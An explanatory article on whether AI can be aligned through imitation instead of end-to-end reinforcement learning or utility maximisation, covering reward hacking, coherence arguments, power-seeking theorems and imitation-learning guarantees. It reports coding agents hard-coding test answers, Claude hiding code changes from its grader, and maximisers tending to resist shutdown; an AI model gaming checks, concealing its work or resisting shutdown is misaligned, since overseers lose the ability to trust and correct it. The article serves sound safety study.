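# Can AI be aligned without end-to-end reinforcement learning or explicit utility functions?

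## Rewards, utility functions and the question at issue

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their users intend. Much of its literature starts from the worry that if designers build a system to maximise a measure that leaves out something they care about, a capable enough system will tend to exploit the omission. Some researchers propose to give up maximising and instead build systems that copy people, make predictions or do one narrow job, without ever training them to bring about results. Supporters and critics of this idea often use the same few terms to mean different things.

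A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

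*Supervised learning* adjusts a model's parameters using examples. The trainer supplies an input and the correct output, and each adjustment makes the correct output more probable. *Imitation learning* trains a system to output what a demonstrator, usually a human, would do in the same situation. *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it with a self-driving car. A person drives while the car records its camera and lidar readings and the driver's steering and gear changes. Supervised learning then trains a network to predict the driver's action from the readings. This method, the simplest form of imitation learning, is called behavioural cloning.

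In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, and the training process scores its behaviour with a number, the *reward*, then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. The system isn't given correct outputs, so it has to find good behaviour by trial and error, and the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome. A planner that has one computes the expected utility of each available action, which is the sum of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome) over all outcomes, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a route planner's utility is minus the minutes of travel. Road A always takes 30 minutes. Road B takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2, which averages 28, so the planner picks B.

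### When the score is wrong

The best-known case of a bad score comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016), which describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players.

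The learning algorithm worked and the score was the game's own, but the resulting behaviour was useless as racing. The *specification problem* is the difficulty of writing or learning a score whose maximum is what the designers want. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Leike and colleagues give an example from machine translation. BLEU, a common automatic score, is a poor proxy for good translation, and systems that optimise it directly produce degenerate output. They proposed learning the reward from users' feedback instead of writing it down. For the racing game, OpenAI had already suggested having the agent copy human players, since nearly all of them try to finish the race.

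Ten years later the problem is still open. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Joseph Rogero (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, surveys the evidence. Rogero describes coding agents that hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, and finds no remedy that has held up as capabilities grow. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded it.

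Rogero also cites a network that learned from labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. It relied partly on recognising which hospitals the scans came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, though a stricter usage would exclude it because the network took no actions and received no reward. Under either usage, the network learned to do well on a measure without achieving the aim behind it, and this fault can arise in supervised learning as well as reinforcement learning.

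### Two denials

"Without reinforcement learning" describes how a system was trained, while "without an explicit utility function" describes how it chooses. Once training is over, the designers can delete the reward and the policy will act exactly as before. If they delete the route planner's utility function, the planner can no longer choose a road.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on deep reinforcement learning, argues that reward works differently from a utility function. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, whereas reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever internal routines recognised the trash and put it away, but doesn't make the robot believe that a clean room is worth a certain number of points. The essay also claims that such agents will not come to value reward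 for its own sake. This stronger claim is contested, but the distinction between reward and utility does not depend on it.

Since the two denials are independent, there are four cases.

| | Explicit utility function | No explicit utility function |
|---|---|---|
| **No reinforcement learning** | A route planner that minimises expected minutes | A driving network cloned from a human driver |
| **Reinforcement learning** | AlphaZero, which searches for winning moves | The CoastRunners boat |

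AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its designers specified that a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It learned to estimate the outcome of a position by reinforcement learning on games against itself, and during play it searches for the move with the best expected result. The boat has only the behaviour that its score strengthened, with no such ranking of race results to consult.

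People who treat the two denials as one make two kinds of mistake. One is to infer that a system has no push towards outcomes because nobody wrote it a utility function, but the boat is a counterexample. The other is to infer the same thing from the absence of reinforcement learning. The route planner was not shaped by reward, yet it will send drivers through flooded roads if its designers forget to account for them. The proposals in dispute are mostly in the same category as the cloned driver, for which both denials hold. The word "explicit" leaves open whether such a system might still behave *as if* it had a utility function.

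### What "end-to-end" adds

Reinforcement learning comes in milder and stronger kinds. In the end-to-end kind, the trainer rewards the final result of a long chain of the system's own actions, whatever the steps were. The simplest algorithm of this sort changes the network's adjustable numbers θ as follows:

change in θ ∝ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π is the policy, aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the history up to that step, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction of adjustment that makes that action more probable. R is the reward for the whole run, usually after subtracting the average reward of comparable runs. The same R multiplies every term. If an agent takes 200 steps to repair a program and the tests pass, all 200 steps become more probable, including pointless detours and any step that edited the tests.

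Leike and colleagues use the term "credit assignment" for the underlying difficulty of working out which past actions deserve credit for an outcome. Training over many runs mostly resolves it. Pointless detours occur about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel. Steps that help the tests pass become more likely, whether they fix the bug or edit the tests.

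The formula for imitation is almost the same, except that R disappears and the actions aₜ are the demonstrator's instead of the system's own. Nothing that happens after step t then affects the update for step t. This technical difference is small, but the safety argument depends on it. Consequences feed back into the policy in reinforcement learning, but in imitation they do so only through the demonstrator, who presumably had some reason for acting that way.

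### How developers train language models now

No leading language model is a pure case of either method. Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In effect, it imitates the text's author, which is now sometimes another model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 375-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The pretraining material included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. If reinforcement learning shaped the models that generate such text, a model pretrained on it imitates behavior that reinforcement learning helped produce.

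*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training the model on chosen examples of good answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the objective is still next-token prediction, now on pairs of prompts and responses.

*Preference training* has two main versions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several of the model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training usually penalizes the model for moving far from a *reference policy*, a copy of the model from before this stage. The newer version, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO needs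 neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop.

In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check such as a test suite replaces the learned judge. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on these methods, sums up the stages: fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers used RLVR to train five specialists in areas such as search and tool use. This was end-to-end reinforcement learning in the full sense, because each specialist acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded.

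The order and relative length of the training stages vary. *K2-Horizon* starts with 4.7 days of reinforcement learning, merges the five specialists into one model and then fine-tunes it on demonstrations for 8.6 days. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Apertus 1.5 through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that a model with 32 billion parameters took about 47 days for pretraining and related stages, then about 9 days for everything else. They later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors. They also made a variant that skips fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained network.

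The largest companies publish less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" and mentions paid workers who choose between outputs.

Giving up end-to-end reinforcement learning would therefore remove RLVR but leave pretraining, fine-tuning and DPO in place. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a borderline case. Its reward applies to a whole answer and is used to train every token in it, but an episode is often only one reply long, and the reward reflects how much a reader liked the reply rather than its later effects. None of these recipes uses a written utility function at any stage. The reward model comes closest because it assigns numbers, but it typically scores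 answers rather than states of the world, and the finished model can run without it.

### A help desk

In a toy example, each member of a company's support staff normally closes 10 tickets a day and solves the customer's problem in 9 of them. On one working day in 1,000, someone closes 40 tickets without reading them and solves none of the problems. The company wants an AI system to do the job, and the reward is the number of tickets closed.

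Let p be the probability that the system spends a given day closing tickets unread. Then the expected numbers per day are:

tickets closed = 10(1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p

tickets solved = 9(1 − p)

The first line rises with p up to p = 1, so a pure maximiser closes tickets unread every day, while a perfect imitator keeps the staff's p of 0.001.

| Over 1,000 days | Tickets closed | Tickets solved |
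|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 10,030 | 8,991 |
| Pure maximiser | 40,000 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning can move a system from the first row to the second without anyone intending it. Suppose training starts with a system that copies the staff and runs for 1,000 simulated days. The chance that the bad day occurs at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If it does, it earns 40, compared with 10 for an ordinary day, so the update makes it more likely to happen again. Developers can stop training at any point or keep the system close to the staff's habits.

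Maximising is harmful here only because the score is wrong. If the company had rewarded solved tickets, the maximiser would have settled on p = 0 and done slightly better than the staff. Companies end up with scores like this one because a computer can count closed tickets automatically, while finding out whether a problem is solved means asking the customer.

The imitator is flawed too, because it reproduces the bad day along with the good ones. If a company ran 10,000 copies, about ten of them would be having a bad day on any given day. The example also assumes that the imitator copies perfectly, which no real training process achieves.

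### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that systems built without end-to-end reinforcement learning or explicit utility functions suffice for safe, highly capable AI. The claim fails if such systems are too weak for the work people want from advanced AI, or if they become dangerous in other ways, for instance because goals form inside them anyway.

The weak claim is that, of two equally capable systems, the one built without end-to-end reinforcement learning or an explicit utility function is safer. This could still be true if imitators turn out to have limited capability, because it only compares systems of equal capability. But developers use reinforcement learning specifically to make models more capable, so it is hard to find two equally capable systems on which to test the claim. In the help desk example, the weak claim implies that a company choosing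 between an imitator and a maximiser of equal skill should take the imitator, while the strong claim is that the imitator will be good enough at every job that matters.

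## Whether competent behaviour requires a utility function

A driving network trained to imitate a human driver has no explicit utility function. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that this matters less than it seems, because any agent that becomes capable enough will act as if it had one, and such agents are dangerous. If they are right, leaving out the utility function makes a system safer only until it becomes that capable.

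### The argument from coherence

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing in 2023 as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly as follows before attacking it:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
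2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.
4. Agents of this kind are likely to pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change them.

"Represent" here means only that the agent's choices match those of something that calculates utilities, whether or not the agent calculates any itself. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the usual reason for the second premise: an agent much smarter than people could spot any of its own mistakes that people could spot, and it would correct those worth correcting.

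The mathematics goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who studied preferences between *lotteries*, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. They proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
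- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third thing to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough.

The link to losses comes from *money pumps*, series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers a Monday train ticket to a Tuesday one, a Tuesday ticket to a Wednesday one, and a Wednesday ticket to a Monday one. These preferences violate transitivity. The agent will pay $5 to swap a ticket for one it prefers, and it starts with a Wednesday ticket and $100. A dealer swaps its ticket for the Tuesday one, leaving it with $95, then for the Monday one, leaving $90, and then for the Wednesday one, leaving $85. The agent now has its original ticket and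 $15 less. After six rounds of these trades, it has $10 left.

An agent with foresight would lose less. If it knows the three offers in advance, and that the series ends when it refuses one, it can work out that going past the Tuesday ticket leads back to Wednesday, so it stops after the first swap. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms, and arguments of this type are meant to work even against agents that know every offer beforehand.

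### An agent that escapes the pump

Thornley examined the theorems cited for the first premise and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives, due to Savage and to Bolker and Jeffrey, connect axioms to expected utility and do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem covers dominated policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

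The remaining arguments are the money pumps, and Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume it. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but rules out what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, and will prefer one if someone adds a dollar to it. An agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album might also take either, and still have no preference after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument, because an agent facing two options has to pick one, but an agent can pick one without preferring it or being indifferent.

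In a money pump against preference gaps, the agent starts with the egg and $100 (the amounts are illustrative), and a dealer offers the album in exchange for both. If the agent accepts, the dealer then offers the egg and $99 for the album. The agent has no preference at either step. If it tosses a coin both times, one time in four it ends up with the egg and $99 when it could have kept the egg and $100.

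The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and $100, it refuses the egg and $99 and keeps the album. It has no preference between the album and the egg with $99, so it loses nothing by refusing.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. If an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, the rule may forbid B because the agent prefers A to B, even though it prefers B to C. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C, so it would have kept A if it had foreseen this choice.

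Gustafsson replies that the merits of an option depend only on what the agent can still reach, so whatever it passed up earlier is irrelevant. That is debatable as a standard of rationality, but Thornley finds it weak as a forecast about advanced AI, because agents that remember what they turned down are immune to the pump. The details of the rule matter. John Wentworth had suggested that agents with gaps should trade only for something they strictly prefer. This defeats the dealer above, but it also stops the agent from swapping the egg for the album, so if the second offer is the egg and $101, the agent never reaches it.

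Critics in the comments under the essay found completeness reasonable, and one asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system that lacks it. They also objected that an AI could violate the axioms in one trivial respect that never comes up and otherwise behave exactly like a maximiser. That objection doesn't make the first premise true, but it limits how much safety follows from Thornley's result. A gap in an AI's preferences might protect people if it were in the right place, for instance between finishing a task and being switched off rather than between eggs and albums, but designers would have to put it there.

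### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah attacks the last step of the argument. Grant that one can represent a capable agent as maximising expected utility. One can do the same for everything else. Take any policy at all and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the policy maximises U. (If an action can end the run early, U must also give no points after the first deviation.) Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both are expected utility maximisers in this sense, but nobody can exploit either, and neither will gather resources or fight its operators.

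Even the ticket buyer maximizes a utility function if that function gives it a point for every swap. Its $15 is a loss only if it cares about the ticket and the money it ends up with. So the money pump shows that an agent which cares about outcomes should have consistent preferences about them. The claim that an agent cares about outcomes needs separate support.

Shah's claim that any agent can be represented as a maximiser is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents cannot, because their utility functions take different things into account. Shah's function scores whole histories, including actions, so it can reward an agent for remembering what it has turned down. Thornley asks whether numbers attached to the prizes could reproduce the agent's preferences between them, and no such numbers exist for an agent with a gap in its preferences.

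Shah also argues that a slightly wrong utility function does not always lead to catastrophe. If the function mistakenly approves one history in which somebody stubs a toe, the result is a stubbed toe. The common warning that even slight errors are catastrophic applies to functions that get some high-level concept wrong, which are a small and special class.

Shah denies only that intelligence alone implies goals, and leaves open the possibility that people will build goal-directed agents anyway. Shah also expects an agent that maximises an *explicitly represented* utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. This gives some support to designers who want to avoid writing one explicitly.

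*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply, accepts the logic of Shah's argument but holds that it misses an important connection. The reply argues that the test should be how useful it is to model a system as a maximiser, which is a matter of degree. To apply Shah's U to the twitching robot, an observer must already know everything the robot will do. An observer who knows only that a strong chess program is trying to win can predict that it will beat an amateur, even without being able to predict any of its moves.

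Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes agents towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is plausible for systems whose training scores final results. If the score is the money left at the end of the day, training will weed out policies that buy the same ticket over and over. It is much less plausible for a system trained to copy people, because its training favours fidelity and people are not very coherent. If help-desk staff contradict themselves on one request in fifty, a more accurate imitator will do so equally often.

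In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales comes to the compatible view that, at least sometimes, a formal model of how an advanced AI makes decisions matters less than what goals, if any, the AI is likely to develop.

### Three meanings of "has a goal"

Participants in this dispute often conflate three properties. A system is *describable by a utility function* if its behaviour fits one. It *contains a represented goal* if some part of it stands for an outcome to bring about, so that changing that part redirects its behaviour. It *searches over consequences* if it predicts the results of different actions and uses those predictions to choose among them.

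| | Describable by a utility function | Contains a represented goal | Searches over consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Yes | In a thin sense: the set temperature | No |
| **Chess engine (AlphaZero)** | Yes | Yes: winning the game | Yes, over board positions |
| **Human imitator** | Yes | Depends on what formed in training | Depends on what formed in training |

By Shah's construction every entry in the first column has to be "yes", so the column carries no information about danger.

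A thermostat has something like a goal, since turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees predictably changes what it does. But if someone leaves a window open in January, it runs the heating all night, because it cannot work out that closing the window would help. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine with even less of a goal, programmed to find anything that looks blue and fire a laser at it. An onlooker might think it wants less blue in the world, but "the robot is not maximizing or minimizing anything", and it has no setting for the amount of blue as the thermostat has for temperature.

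AlphaZero has all three properties but is harmless to anyone who wants to switch it off, because it searches only over chess positions, which don't represent its power switch. Whether a system that searches over consequences is dangerous therefore depends a good deal on which consequences it can model.

The imitator is the hard case because nobody wrote a goal into it, yet it may still plan. A network that has to predict a strong chess player's move in an unfamiliar position may need to look ahead to some extent, as the player does, and its behaviour alone may not show whether it does.

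### Competence without the theorems

The more serious argument for goal-directedness doesn't depend on the theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in 2021 in written exchanges with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, and Thornley quotes parts of them. Yudkowsky complains about people who learn about expected utility and then say they will build an agent that is good at optimising but has no explicit utilities. He writes that "a plan lacking in clumsiness, is possessing of coherence". In his view, an agent's competence comes from the structure of its thinking, and any structure that produces this competence will have the same character, whether or not it contains a number labelled "utility".

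For example, suppose a task takes ten decisions with ten options each, and only one of the ten billion possible sequences succeeds. Guessing would almost certainly fail, so some process has to find the right sequence by trying options or working out where they lead. If nobody has demonstrated the solution and the system finds it anyway, then the system searched over consequences, however its developers trained it. In such a search, a locked door, a missing file and a supervisor who wants to halt the work are all just conditions under which some plans fail. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument that hard feats need an explanation.

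There are at least two replies. The first is that the search happened elsewhere. A thermostat keeps a room warm by following a rule that engineers worked out. An imitator likewise inherits plans that people found by trial and error over centuries, and much valuable work may consist of recombining them. The second is that the search can stay narrow. A route planner searches thousands of routes but no other kinds of action, because its map contains only roads. Eric Drexler goes further and claims that even a large system of narrow services is not a single maximiser.

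The disagreement depends on how much of the work people want from advanced AI requires new search with a broad view of the world. Yudkowsky's side is hard to assess because so much of it rests on trained intuition. He tells Ngo that fully grasping the idea would require exercises he doesn't know how to set.

### Which outcomes most settings favour

Even a system that does choose among outcomes may choose badly, or by a method nothing like maximising. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this makes less difference to whether the system tends to seek power than one might hope.

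They start with a simplified Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. Give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | What a maximiser picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

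Four of the six orderings favour staying alive because more of the outcomes require it. Turner and Tadepalli say an agent seeks power when it moves to a state from which it can still reach many different outcomes, and Pac-Man can reach none once he is dead.

The general result replaces utilities with any adjustable settings θ. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision rule is *n-retargetable* from A to B if every θ that makes A more likely than B has n distinct rearrangements that make B more likely, and no two such θ share any of them. Each setting that favours A is therefore matched with n settings of its own that favour B, so among all the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2.

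The theorem doesn't require an agent that maximises utility. A rule that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three. Another rule that Turner and Tadepalli describe takes a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only on a 1, so it survives on five of the six settings. A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Choosing a random outcome is also different from pressing random buttons, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

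The rule must be competent enough to reach the outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of traps and treasure, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room. No choice of rewards for the items will make it leave, so it isn't retargetable toward outcomes outside that room. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may stay in the first room, where there is a key, if a key is worth more than a sword. If the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, partly because being easy to direct at new tasks makes them useful.

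One of their examples bears on Shah's twitching robot. In it, the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless its first action is "down", one of five available. If its decision rule responds to rewards attached to actions, at least four times as many settings of those rewards favour some other action as favour "down", so the player dies under most settings. The tendency to survive appears only in rules that respond to where actions lead. Utility functions like Shah's, which score actions, give no such tendency, and changing the scores only makes the robot twitch differently.

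The theorem is limited as a forecast because it counts every rearrangement equally, whereas developers choose their settings on purpose. Applying it to trained agents also requires assuming that different rewards instil different goals, which Turner and Tadepalli label as speculation.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" analyses planning and reinforcement learning, and suggests that its theorem might extend to other kinds of training. For an imitator that takes instructions, the obvious setting to vary is the instruction. An assistant that anyone can point at any task is retargetable in the ordinary sense, even if its developers never used a reward. If it carries out instructions by choosing whatever achieves the result, the counting argument applies to it, since most tasks go better if the assistant is still running. If it carries them out the way its demonstrators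 would, it should also copy the limits they observe. For example, support staff with a backlog don't usually try to stop their manager from moving them to another team.

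## Imitation learning and the argument that it is safe

Training by imitation adjusts the network to maximise

Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is now the demonstrator's action at step t and hₜ is still the history before it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list robotics, autonomous driving and text generation among the applications. For a language model, each action is a token.

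Suppose a support agent answers a certain complaint with a refund 70 percent of the time and a replacement 30 percent of the time. An imitator that offers a refund with probability q has an average score of

0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this peaks at −0.61 when q is 0.7. At q = 0.99 it falls to −1.39, so an imitator that exaggerates the agent's preference does worse. Suppose the trainer rewards customer ratings instead, and refunds earn 4.5 stars on average while replacements earn 4.4. The best policy is then to offer a refund every time, unless the model can find a third response that earns 5 stars. Imitation gives no credit for that third response because the agent never used it. Perfect training would make an imitator indistinguishable from the demonstrator, but it could make a reward maximiser behave unlike any person.

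### The simple argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an article in *AI Magazine*, build a short safety argument on this difference. Its steps are roughly:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. So a system that took control and then allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of any human.
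4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitation learner would probably not cause human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter do not extend this argument to reinforcement learners that make long-term plans, which are rewarded for competence rather than for resembling people. They want regulators to restrict these learners but not imitators. Most of their article responds to scenarios in which an imitator develops an internal goal, which is a separate dispute. Even if the argument works, it covers only extinction and does not rule out an imitator that commits fraud as often as humans do.

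Premise 1 is true, but perhaps for a reason that doesn't help the argument. A commenter on a forum post by Grilo (2024) that links to the article accepted the conclusion but objected that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to. History therefore doesn't show what people would do with that much power. The argument has to depend on Premise 2, which is a guess about human nature. I think most readers would find it plausible if they pictured their own families among the dead.

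Cohen and Hutter make a relevant point in reply to a different scenario, in which someone prompts an imitator with the opening of a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. The imitator continues as a human author would, and no human author can write a takeover plan that would work. An accurate imitator copies people's inability along with their habits. But this makes the imitator safe because it is weak, and the critic points out that one can make any AI proposal safe by limiting what the system can do. Their reply supports the claim that imitators are safe better than the claim that they are both safe and powerful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

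Premise 4 is less secure than it looks, because a machine may be unable to do what the human does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95 percent of trials, and the pile collapses on the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail exactly as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, a slow success matches none of the demonstrations, while a failure matches 5 percent of them. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time. One fix, which Christiano considers sensible, is to have the robot maximise some score for good stacking, but this brings back the maximising that imitation was meant to avoid.

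The argument also depends on the demonstrators being human, so it doesn't cover what a language model learns from text written by other models. Still, imitation seems to account for some of the good behaviour of current systems. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that future AI based on reinforcement learning will be very hard to align, but argues that imitation is why it's easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from today's language models.

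### How close is close enough

No real imitator is perfect, so the argument needs a measure of closeness. The *KL divergence* of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Let P give the probability of each possible run when the demonstrator acts, and Q the same when the imitator acts. Maximising the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions amounts to minimising KL(P‖Q), which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a limit on how much the probability of any event can change:

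|P(event) − Q(event)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the divergence is 0.0002, the limit is √0.0001, or 0.01. That is excellent for everyday performance. If the support staff solve a problem in 90 percent of runs, the imitator solves it in 89 to 91 percent. But if the staff cause some disaster in one run in a million, the imitator could cause it in slightly more than one run in 100, about 10,000 times as often, and still satisfy Pinsker's inequality.

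The inequality has to hold for every event, so it is loose for rare ones. Solving for the worst case directly gives tighter limits, which depend on the order of the two distributions:

| | Demonstrator causes the disaster once in a million runs | Demonstrator never causes it |
|---|---|---|
| **KL(demonstrator‖imitator) = 0.0002** | Imitator: up to about 1 in 4,800 | Imitator: up to 1 in 5,000 |
| **KL(imitator‖demonstrator) = 0.0002** | Imitator: up to about 1 in 16,000 | Imitator: never |

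People worried about disasters would prefer the guarantee in the bottom row, because it rules out whatever the demonstrator would never do. Imitation training aims for the one in the top row. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note that such training can typically be expected to make the divergence small only in that direction. The training data hardly penalise an imitator for leaving a small chance of something the demonstrator would never do. For example, if an imitator gives a disaster one chance in 5,000 per run, its total score on 1,000 disaster-free demonstrations drops by only 0.2.

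### Asking the demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, get a stronger kind of guarantee by letting the imitator hand decisions back to the demonstrator. They also drop an assumption of earlier theory, that the world restarts after each attempt, as it does for a driving system that gets a new car whenever it crashes. Their imitator works as follows:

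1. It starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following and gives each a prior weight.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so policies that predicted the action gain weight.
3. It treats a policy as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all heavier ones. The designers choose α, a small number.
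4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible policy assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

With two plausible policies for handling a complaint, the calculation might look like this:

| | Refund | Replacement | Close the account | Ask |
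|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible policy A** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| **Plausible policy B** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| **Imitator** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

The imitator won't close the account on its own while any plausible policy implies that the demonstrator never would.

The theory rests on three assumptions. The demonstrator's true policy must be on the list, with some prior weight w. The designers must set α below w, and preferably far below. For the results about events, the world and the demonstrator must also react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Then, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy remains plausible forever, and as long as it does,

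π_imitator(a | h) ≤ (1 + θ) × π_demonstrator(a | h)

for every action a and history h, where θ is the probability of asking at that step. The proof is short. The lowest probability on a list that includes the truth cannot exceed the truth, and the extra θ covers the occasions when the demonstrator is asked and picks a.

Since θ is at most 1, the imitator at most doubles the probability of any single action. If the demonstrator's chance of pressing a disastrous button is at most one in a billion in any situation, the imitator's chance is at most two in a billion per step. If the demonstrator would never press it, neither would the imitator. Pinsker's inequality gives no such guarantee, because it limits the difference between two probabilities and not their ratio.

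An imitator that always asked would satisfy the inequality trivially, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that asking becomes rare. Summed over all time, the expected value of θ³ is at most

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of available actions. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often.

In their toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients. The imitator considers about half a million possible policies. A client quits after strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right pattern, and some quit at the first restaurant without a Michelin star. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 times on average and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked at about 4 percent of the steps that required one.

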